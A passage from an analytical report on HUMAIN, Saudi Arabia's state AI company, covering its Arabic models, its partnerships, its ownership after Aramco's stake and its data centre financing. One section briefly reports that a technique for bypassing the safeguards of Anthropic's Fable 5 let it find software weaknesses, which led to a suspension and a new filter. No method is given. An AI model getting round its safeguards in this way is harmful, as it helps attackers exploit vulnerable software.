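A ranking by outsiders would also be more convincing than HUMAIN's own. In *HELM Arabic*, the best open-weight model was a large Qwen model, which averaged 78.6%. That score can't safely be compared with HUMAIN's 89.37%, because Mai and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and HUMAIN may not have. They also found that their first version had left out the passages that some ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA questions were about. The corrected version of June 2026 changed some scores slightly, and the 78.6% dates from before the correction.

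Open models built for Arabic did worse in that ranking than general ones, as one would expect from the ALLaM scores. Their age may explain this, since the newest of those Arabic model families dated from October 2024. Arabic.AI helped produce the ranking and its own model came first, so the ranking isn't fully independent either. However, it publishes every question and answer for others to check.

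### How far from the frontier

No one seems to have published a score for humain-m3's general ability. MiniMax promotes the base model for writing software, working through long tasks with tools, and handling images and video. It can take in a million tokens at once. humain-m3 may have kept all these abilities, or it may have lost some while learning Arabic, which the ALLaM team found can happen. HUMAIN calls it a "frontier Arabic-language model", but the evidence supports that only for Arabic exam questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since September.

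HUMAIN could try to train a much larger model itself. The 35,000 chips that the US government approved are almost nine times as many as Amin says ALLaM needed, and each is far more powerful. But he names a shortage of researchers with the necessary experience, as well as computing, as an obstacle to building a frontier model. A long training run would also occupy machines that HUMAIN could rent out, and Amin says he sells all his capacity in advance. A private company would probably keep the customers. The Saudi state, as HUMAIN's owner, could order the training run anyway, but it apparently hasn't, which suggests that it is content, for now, to have others do the training.

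State-owned developers can also build their own base models. The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute adapts its own Falcon models to Arabic instead of buying a base model from abroad. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* describes how its developers cleaned their Arabic text and added more dialect. Falcon isn't a frontier model either, but the institute is able to build its successor.

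### Cohere, Mistral and Reflection AI

Three further agreements could bring HUMAIN new models or help its staff learn to build them. Each is with a more experienced developer.

| Partner | Models | Computing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere (Canada) | Joint development of Arabic and specialised models | HUMAIN reserves capacity for Cohere | Capacity due by the end of 2027 |
| Mistral (France) | Joint work on cybersecurity, voice and Arabic | Mistral will "explore" using HUMAIN's sites | No dates published |
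| Reflection AI (United States) | HUMAIN hosts Reflection's first generally available model | The two will explore training on HUMAIN's machines | Model expected by the end of 2026 |

The Cohere agreement was HUMAIN's first significant move to develop models with an outside lab, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models*. Until then, HUMAIN had used ALLaM for its own needs, for its applications and on its Horizon computers. Mistral (2026) values its collaboration with HUMAIN at "hundreds of millions of Euros", but doesn't say who pays whom or how much of the money is for models. Its statement mostly describes what the companies plan or will explore, and warns that actual results may differ.

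HUMAIN's firm commitment to Reflection AI is to host its model. Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN, Reflection AI join forces on sovereign AI deployment*, reports that HUMAIN will run the model on machines in the kingdom, and that any training there would come later. Amin described the partnership more ambitiously to Martin, as a way to keep teaching his own staff "how we tune, optimize, and improve Allam to be a frontier model". If that works, it will do more to answer the sceptics than hosting more models. Good evidence would be a technical paper, like the one from 2024, in which HUMAIN's engineers explain how they trained a large model themselves.

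### A shop for other people's models

HUMAIN sells access to humain-m3 and other models through a platform called HUMAIN Node. It took an early step towards this in 2025, when it hosted OpenAI models with Groq. According to HUMAIN (2025), the models were available in Saudi Arabia on the day of their release, and the larger one ran at over 500 tokens a second.

Node is meant to let a business switch to a better model without rebuilding its computing, data or security arrangements, according to Middle East AI News. Its July 2026 article *HUMAIN building national AI orchestration platform* reported that Amin's plan also included software that picks a model for each task. The software might send a simple translation to a small, cheap model and a legal contract to a large one. Amin's ultimate goal is the world's lowest cost per token.

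Reselling other developers' models is a reasonable business, and a company with cheap electricity may do well at it. When customers can swap one model for another in an afternoon, HUMAIN earns its margin on the computing, and ALLaM becomes one of many models it offers. Amin seems comfortable with this and compares HUMAIN to Switzerland, a neutral place for open models from anywhere.

In November he announced that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. Alhamawi doesn't name the model's maker in the summary, but writes that HUMAIN will "own its entire stack". HUMAIN can own much of that stack, including the building, the machines and a copy of the weights. If another company trained the model, though, owning these won't give HUMAIN the ability to make its successor.

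### The cut-off of June 2026

Amin tells sceptics that HUMAIN doesn't need to train a frontier model to be independent. The American cut-off he and Martin discussed was almost certainly the suspension of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic had released them on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same weaknesses. It later trained a new filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls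 on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Fable suspension lasted less than three weeks and didn't single out Saudi Arabia. But a foreign ministry or bank that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost that service in an evening, with no warning and nobody to appeal to.

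Other governments were already moving towards open weights. The number of national AI projects that train open-weight models locally more than doubled between late 2024 and June 2026, according to a count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited by 华尔街见闻.

### What a local copy protects

Suppose a Saudi hospital uses humain-m3 to summarise patients' records, on a server in Riyadh that holds the weights. The weights take up about 430 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so they fit on a single large AI server. If MiniMax went bankrupt or the Chinese government told it to stop serving foreigners, the hospital's model would keep working as before. MiniMax couldn't raise the price of each answer or retire the version the hospital had tested, and the records wouldn't leave the country. Amin is right about these advantages, which an ordinary subscription to an American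 model doesn't offer.

The drawback of this protection is that whoever runs a local copy also becomes responsible for its safety. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 for all its users at once. If somebody finds a dangerous trick that works on humain-m3, HUMAIN can fix the copies it runs, but not those that others have downloaded.

Having the weights doesn't remove all legal dependence on MiniMax. HUMAIN plans to release humain-m3 under the same licence as its base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, that licence allows free non-commercial use, but companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need MiniMax's written permission to use the model commercially. HUMAIN has presumably negotiated its own terms, but a large Saudi bank that downloaded the weights would still need permission from MiniMax, which is based in Shanghai. If MiniMax refused, it couldn't switch off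 the bank's copy, but a bank that cares about its reputation is unlikely to ignore the licence.

And the hospital's server would still run on chips that HUMAIN can replace only with American permission.

### Where the next model comes from

A local copy also becomes outdated. HUMAIN can add information about new drugs or laws to humain-m3 by training it further, which is the kind of work its inherited team knows. But further training can't bring the model up to the standard of a much better successor, because the improvement would come from the successor's original training. Developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and much of their method private, so HUMAIN couldn't repeat that training even if it had enough chips, and it has to wait for somebody to publish a new base model.

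The ALLaM team started with Meta's Llama 2. Meta and MiniMax both published their models' weights because it served their interests. Either company could withhold the weights of its next model, and a government worried about what that model could do might require it to.

Having several suppliers reduces this risk. HUMAIN has used or arranged to use models from China, the United States and France, and Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) notes that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing large American partnerships. If MiniMax stopped publishing its models, HUMAIN could add Arabic to one from Mistral or Reflection AI instead, and Node would make the change fairly easy for customers. But this only works while at least one strong developer keeps publishing. If very capable models seemed too dangerous to release, all the developers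 might stop at about the same time, and HUMAIN would be left with the models it had already downloaded.

Amin calls open weights his strategy for the "short term" and expects the region to catch up eventually. The strategy is a sound way to keep existing services running, but it gives Saudi Arabia no say in what the next generation of models can do, how their makers test them, or whether anyone publishes them.

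## Who pays, and whether the company stays with the state

Training its own large model would make HUMAIN less dependent on other developers, but it would add to costs the PIF already seems unwilling to cover alone. If HUMAIN's ownership changes again before 2030, the most likely reason is the need for money, which may also have contributed to the earlier change.

### From one shareholder to two

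PIF owned all of HUMAIN when the company launched in May 2025. On 28 October that year, PIF and Aramco announced a non-binding term sheet under which PIF would keep a majority, Aramco would get "a significant minority stake", and both would put AI assets and staff into the company. They gave no price or percentage. The deal still needed a binding contract and regulators' approval, and it took a year to close.

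Aramco completed the purchase on 1 November 2026 and holds its 49% through a wholly owned subsidiary. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported that it is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026. Aramco is also adding AI, computing and digital assets that neither side has valued publicly. The joint statement reproduced by Abdel Azim describes the cash as a contribution from Aramco to HUMAIN, so the PIF seems to have accepted a smaller share without receiving that money itself.

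If Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash bought 49% of HUMAIN and the other assets it contributed were worth nothing, the whole company would be worth about $5.3 billion. Half of that would be Aramco's cash, leaving $2.7 billion for everything HUMAIN had before, which is less than the $3 billion it had put into xAI alone. So Aramco's other assets may be worth a good deal, HUMAIN may have large debts, or the PIF may have given Aramco a generous price. Aramco and the PIF belong to the same state and have less reason to haggle than unrelated parties, so I wouldn't rely much on the price as a guide to what an outside investor would pay.

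### How much the state still owns

Aramco's shares trade on the Saudi stock exchange, so private investors now indirectly own a small part of HUMAIN. According to Invezz's *Saudi Aramco's profit falls 12% in 2025, announces $3B buyback* (2026), the state held nearly 81.5% of Aramco directly in March 2026, the PIF held another 16%, and other investors held the remaining 2.5%. Multiplying each of these by Aramco's 49% stake in HUMAIN gives each holder's indirect, or "look-through", stake in HUMAIN through Aramco.

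| Final owner | Calculation | Share of HUMAIN |
|---|---|---|
| PIF, directly | | 51.0% |
| PIF, through Aramco | 49% × 16% | 7.8% |
| Saudi state, through Aramco | 49% × 81.5% | 39.9% |
| Other Aramco shareholders | 49% × 2.5% | 1.2% |

The state owns about 98.8% of HUMAIN indirectly, through the company's two shareholders. Because the state controls both shareholders, "state-owned" is still accurate, and so is "full state ownership" in the sense used here. Aramco's other shareholders have no vote at HUMAIN.

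They haven't contributed much either. If Aramco had paid out the $2.6 billion as a dividend, the state and the PIF would have received all but about $65 million of it. On these figures, the deal hardly expanded private sector participation, though the PIF's deputy governor, Yazeed Al-Humied, presented it as part of an effort to do that across the fund's portfolio.

The state has moved Aramco shares between its own bodies before. The PIF received 4% of Aramco in 2022, then worth around $80 billion. Its subsidiary Sanabil Investments received another 4% in 2023, and other PIF companies received 8% in March 2024, according to TRENDS MENA. These transfers made the fund much richer but brought the country no new money.

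Some foreign money might reach HUMAIN indirectly through Aramco. Annahar's *Aramco's $35 billion asset sale drive accelerates amid war disruptions* describes an asset sale programme, which Aramco hasn't officially announced, and an $11 billion lease deal for gas processing plants with a BlackRock group. Foreign investors may be supplying some of the cash that Aramco can spend on AI, but their claim on gas plants gives them no say over HUMAIN.

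### What 3 GW costs

In his September 2026 interview with Martin, Amin wouldn't give HUMAIN's exact capital needs but offered the industry average of $11–12 million per megawatt as a guide. At that rate, 3 GW would cost $33–36 billion.

Amin's figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. He was talking about data centres, whose largest customers bring their own chips, and his figure matches American construction costs. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* gives a range of $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt for the United States and Canada, explicitly excluding AI chips.

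Estimates that include the chips are more than three times as high. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, puts the upfront cost of a typical 1 GW AI data centre at $38 billion. At that rate, 3 GW would cost $114 billion. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

That total is approximate. Epoch AI modelled a data centre run by a large American cloud company and counted only the power that the computing equipment can draw. It assumed the whole building uses 14% more, so if HUMAIN's 3 GW includes cooling, the cost would fall to about $100 billion.

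The Saudi government seems to expect a bill of this size. *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), an investor brochure from the communications ministry (MCIT), gives national ambitions for 2030 of 3 GW of capacity and $130 billion in cumulative capital spending. Oddly, the capacity figure is the same as HUMAIN's own target, although other companies are building in the country too. The ministry may expect HUMAIN to be involved in nearly all the construction, or one of the two numbers may be imprecise.

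### Thirty percent from shareholders

Amin wants shareholders to provide 30% of the money and third parties 70%. He told Martin that HUMAIN was "not there yet" but getting close, and did not give the current split. Those proportions are fairly normal for infrastructure. The advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal estimated that the Saudi AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030 if the country builds about half of its announced capacity. About three-quarters of the money would be debt.

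The dollar value of the 30% depends on who buys the chips. The middle column below assumes that customers supply their own chips for half of the 3 GW. All three columns use $11.5 billion per gigawatt for buildings and Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt for a complete site.

| | Customers buy all chips | Customers buy half | HUMAIN buys all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | $34.5bn | $74bn | $114bn |
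| **Shareholders (30%)** | $10.4bn | $22bn | $34bn |
| **Third parties (70%)** | $24bn | $52bn | $80bn |

Aramco's cash would cover a quarter of the shareholders' part in the first case and about 8% in the last. HUMAIN can therefore save its owners a lot of money by acting as a landlord for Amazon or Microsoft. But it would then have much less computing power of its own for Arabic models or Saudi ministries, a real drawback for a company that is supposed to give the kingdom control over its AI.

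### Money from outside and money moved around

A loan from a Saudi state fund would count as "third party" money towards the 70% in Amin's goal, even though the state would be lending to itself. The table therefore shows where each sum comes from.

| Source | Amount | Stage | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF capital since 2025 | Not published | Ongoing | State |
| Aramco | $2.6bn | Deal closed, cash due in 2026 | Almost all state |
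| National Infrastructure Fund | $0.67bn | Loans signed in November 2026 | State |
| AirTrunk | About $3bn | Announced in October 2025 | Outside investors, perhaps with HUMAIN |
| Debt package | At least $5.3bn | Adviser hired by May 2026 | Lenders unknown |
| Data centre fund | $2.5bn | Planned in September 2026 | Foreign and Saudi investors |

AirTrunk is the clearest case of outside money. Its owners are the American investment firm Blackstone and Canada's public pension fund manager. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh's Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) reported an initial investment of about $3 billion, and Amin said that other firms, such as BlackRock, might join later. He told Martin that Blackstone had committed the $3 billion. The original announcement is less clear about where the money would come from. AirTrunk and HUMAIN were going to finance the sites together, so the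 total could include HUMAIN's own money or bank loans.

The debt package is larger but less certain. Maccioni reported for Reuters in May 2026, citing two unnamed sources, that HUMAIN had hired Goldman Sachs to advise on financing of at least 20 billion riyals ($5.3 billion) for 2 GW of data centres and chips. The buildings alone would cost about $23 billion, so the package could only be a first instalment. No signed package appears to be public.

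The planned $2.5 billion data centre fund would pay for 250 MW that HUMAIN is building with the Saudi contractor Al Moammar, and perhaps eventually for 1 GW. Al-Eqtisadiah's *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Arabic, says the Saudi investment bank BSF Capital will run the fund and raise debt and equity for it. The bank first needed approval from the Capital Market Authority, which could take two to three months. At $10 million per megawatt, the fund could pay for the buildings for all 250 MW but not for the chips. Saudi state bodies could also invest, so some of the money might not be private.

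The National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) is a state lender supervised by the National Development Fund, according to Zawya. Infra's chairman, economy minister Faisal Alibrahim, attended the signing, according to Arab News. He was also on HUMAIN's board in October 2025, and if he still is, he has duties to both the lender and the borrower. Neither side has published the interest rate, the repayment period or any guarantees, so outsiders can't tell whether a commercial bank would have made the same loans.

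The smaller Infra loan, for chips, comes to about $11.7 million per megawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies. That is about 40% of Epoch AI's estimate for computing hardware, so HUMAIN will probably need much more money to fill those 25 MW. Together, the two loans are just over half of the $1.2 billion that Infra and HUMAIN outlined in January 2026.

Through stc, investors other than the PIF indirectly own nearly 19% of the data centres in its joint venture with HUMAIN (38% of stc's 49%), compared with 1.2% of HUMAIN itself. Joint ventures like this let HUMAIN bring in private owners one site at a time while the state keeps the parent company.

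The $3.3 billion from Aramco and Infra is the firmest funding in the table, and nearly all of it comes from the state. The three outside sources would total about $10.8 billion if all the money arrived and none of it overlapped. That would be 45% of what third parties would have to provide for the buildings alone, or 14% if HUMAIN also bought all the chips. Amin's statement that he is getting close to 70% can't be true of the whole 3 GW, though it may be true of the money raised so far.

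### How a customer's promise secures a loan

Lenders want customers to commit in advance, through offtake agreements, because an empty data centre earns nothing and a lender that seized one would have to find tenants for it. If a reliable customer has signed a long contract, the lender can judge that customer's ability to pay rather than the chances of finding tenants.

Suppose HUMAIN builds a 100 MW site for $1.15 billion and borrows 70% of the cost, or $805 million, at 7% over 15 years. It would owe about $88 million a year. Suppose also that each megawatt earns $1.5 million a year in rent after running costs.

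- If customers have contracted for the whole site, it earns $150 million, which covers the payment with a comfortable margin.
- If they have contracted for half, it earns $75 million. HUMAIN would be $13 million short each year until it found more tenants, and the lender would want somebody else to cover the gap.

On these numbers, the half that Infra requires isn't enough to repay the loan, so Infra must be relying partly on later customers or on HUMAIN's owners. Nexithon Technologies similarly says HUMAIN's credit rests on "the shareholder, not the offtake book". American companies have such arrangements too. For example, Google has guaranteed lease payments for the cloud company Fluidstack, according to *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing on these loans by the law firm Clifford Chance. But HUMAIN's backer is a state, which may have reasons other than profit to cover a shortfall.

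Chips are much harder to finance. The chips and other equipment for the same site would cost about $2.65 billion at Epoch AI's prices. If HUMAIN borrowed 70% of that and had to repay it over five years, before the chips became obsolete, it would owe about $450 million a year, five times the payment on the building.

The lender's risk also depends on the terms of the customer's contract. According to Clifford Chance, the largest cloud companies usually sign contracts that outlast the loan and give them few rights to leave. A customer that rents chips as a service may be able to withhold payment if the service is poor, so the lender also takes the risk that HUMAIN runs the machines badly. Penalties for poor service can also reduce payments that look fixed. HUMAIN hasn't operated large sites for long, so a cautious lender has little evidence of how well it runs them.

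The state can make these loans safer without lending money. MCIT offers data centre investors electricity prices fixed for 15 years, the same length as the loan in the example. It also offers to waive customs duty on chips for qualifying projects. These offers seem to be open to HUMAIN's private competitors too.

Some lenders in western Europe have also become less strict and now finance land with a power connection before any customer has signed, according to Clifford Chance. HUMAIN has plenty of such land, but its lenders would have to consider the risk of drone attacks, which lenders in Europe do not. In March 2026, drones directly hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE.

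### The fund's tighter budget

The Public Investment Fund (PIF) reported revenue of $120 billion for 2025 and a net profit of $17 billion, more than twice the previous year's. It has invested over $199 billion in Saudi Arabia since 2021, or about $40 billion a year.

Whether the PIF could pay for HUMAIN by itself again depends on the chips. The shareholders' 30% of the cost of the buildings, spread over four years, would be about $2.6 billion a year. That is a small part of the fund's usual domestic investment, and it could manage it easily. Adding all the chips would bring the total to $8.5 billion a year, about a fifth of that investment, which the fund could manage with some sacrifice. If third parties provided nothing, the PIF would need $28 billion a year, which would crowd out most of what it does in the kingdom.

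It also has other demands on its money and less income from oil. Aramco's total dividends fell from $124 billion in 2024 to $85.5 billion in 2025, according to Invezz. At the shareholdings above, that is about $31 billion less for the government and $6 billion less for the PIF. The PIF presented its latest results under the heading "Maintaining Financial Discipline" (PIF 2026), and Maccioni reports that the fund has changed its strategy and scaled back some of its giga-projects.

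Unlike Neom, HUMAIN has had no announced cuts to its plans. The PIF has mostly asked others to share the cost. That may be a sign of confidence, because the fund could have made the business smaller if it had doubts. Equally, the Crown Prince may want the data centres built whatever the fund's managers think.

The communications ministry's brochure for investors gives an expected annual return of 16–20% on AI data centres, about three times the PIF's annual return since 2017. An owner who believed that figure and had the cash would want to keep as much of HUMAIN as possible. Yet the Saudis are seeking outside investors, so either cash is scarcer than the fund's profits suggest, or they want something else from those investors, or they don't fully believe the brochure.

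### Why sell shares to the public?

Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list HUMAIN in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029 (Hancock 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*). By September 2026 he was assembling a team to prepare for the listings.

Kurt Davis, who advises on debt and capital at Alvarez & Marsal, sees the listing largely as a matter of "funding-discipline" at the PIF. A listing would bring in capital that HUMAIN never has to repay. Audited accounts would also make lenders more comfortable, which should lower the interest on the much larger sums it borrows. He questions the timing because in 2029 HUMAIN would be asking the public to invest halfway through construction, with most of the spending still to come.

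Mohammed Soliman puts more weight on American chips, because American shareholders might help HUMAIN get the easier access that the UAE's A:5 export status gives G42. He also said that HUMAIN will rely on outside investors to pay for its data centres.

If HUMAIN mainly needs money, it should sell to whoever pays the most, and a Saudi pension fund is as good as an American one. If it mainly needs chips, it should look for influential American investors, even at a lower price. A New York listing would help more with money than with chips. It would attract American money, but thousands of small shareholders with a minority of the votes wouldn't make HUMAIN an American company in the way that BIS has asked of G42.

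HUMAIN's actions so far fit a need for money better than a need for chip access. The sale to Aramco and the loans from Infra brought in cash but no American investors. AirTrunk's owners are partly American, but they are investing in data centres and aren't known to have bought shares in HUMAIN. Chip access could still become the stronger motive if Washington refuses a large licence, or if G42 sells a majority to American companies and gets much better terms in return.

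Even a fairly small listing could end the PIF's majority. Its 51% stake would fall below half if HUMAIN issued new shares equal to just over 2% of the enlarged company and the PIF bought none. If new public shares made up 20% of the company, the PIF would have 40.8% and Aramco 39.2%. The state would still control four-fifths of the company, but the PIF would need Aramco's support to win an ordinary vote unless its shares carried extra votes. Aramco could prevent this dilution by selling some of its own shares instead, but then the money would go to Aramco and HUMAIN would raise no new funds.

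A listing would also need a high valuation to make much difference. After Aramco's cash, shareholders still need about $7.8 billion for the buildings alone, less whatever the PIF has already put into them. HUMAIN would have to be worth nearly $39 billion to raise that by selling 20%, about seven times the rough minimum implied by Aramco's cash. That valuation isn't absurd for an AI company in 2026, but investors would want to see the income first.

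HUMAIN hasn't published any revenue or profit. Its revenue is probably small next to the cost of its plans, even on a generous estimate. If it had 20 MW running 10,000 chips and rented out each chip all year at $3 an hour, it would earn about $260 million before paying for electricity, staff or the chips. That is less than 1% of the cost of the buildings for 3 GW.

### HUMAIN as an investor

HUMAIN is also investing while it seeks funding. Its largest known investment is the $3 billion it put into xAI's last funding round before SpaceX bought xAI in early February 2026. HUMAIN says its holding was "converted into SpaceX shares", and SpaceX later went public. Martin calls the investment an early win. HUMAIN doesn't appear to have published the shares' current value.

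The purchase cost more than Aramco is paying in cash for almost half of HUMAIN. The same $3 billion could have covered the shareholders' 30% of a $10 billion construction budget, enough for about 870 MW of buildings. Amin would presumably answer that HUMAIN couldn't have used so many buildings without chips and customers, and that xAI is supposed to become its largest customer. The purchase may also turn out to make financial sense, because HUMAIN can eventually sell SpaceX shares or borrow against them more easily than it could with a half-finished data centre.

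The investment makes HUMAIN harder to judge. A rise in SpaceX's share price could give it a large profit in a year when its data centres lost money, and anyone reading its accounts before a listing would need to separate the two. Saudi state money has also bought part of an American company that trains frontier models, though nothing public suggests that the stake gives HUMAIN any say over Grok.

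HUMAIN's first disclosed startup investment was in Luma AI. Bloomberg's *Saudi's Humain Backs AI Video Startup Luma at $4 Billion Value* (2025) reported that AMD's venture arm and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz joined the $900 million round that HUMAIN led. Experienced investors accepted the same valuation, which is reassuring, but AMD also hopes to sell the chips that Luma will use. Clifford Chance describes similar circular deals elsewhere, such as Nvidia investing in OpenAI, which then leases Nvidia's chips.

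Amin plans to do more of this through HUMAIN's venture fund. In September 2026 he said the fund could be larger than the original $10 billion when it launches, perhaps by the end of the year. He also plans a separate vehicle, Humain Limitless, for AI companies in Saudi Arabia. Soliman calls the venture fund "industrial policy in a venture wrapper" because of the conditions on its money.

The venture fund's $10 billion is almost exactly the shareholders' share of the cost of the buildings for 3 GW. If the PIF and Aramco had to provide both sums, they would be paying for the data centres and also for companies to use them. Outside investors could supply most of the venture money, but they would have to accept a fund that turns down good companies because they don't want to use Saudi computing. A state owner may think the extra demand is worth a lower return, but an American pension fund probably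 won't. The more HUMAIN relies on such investors, the harder it will be to run the fund as industrial policy.
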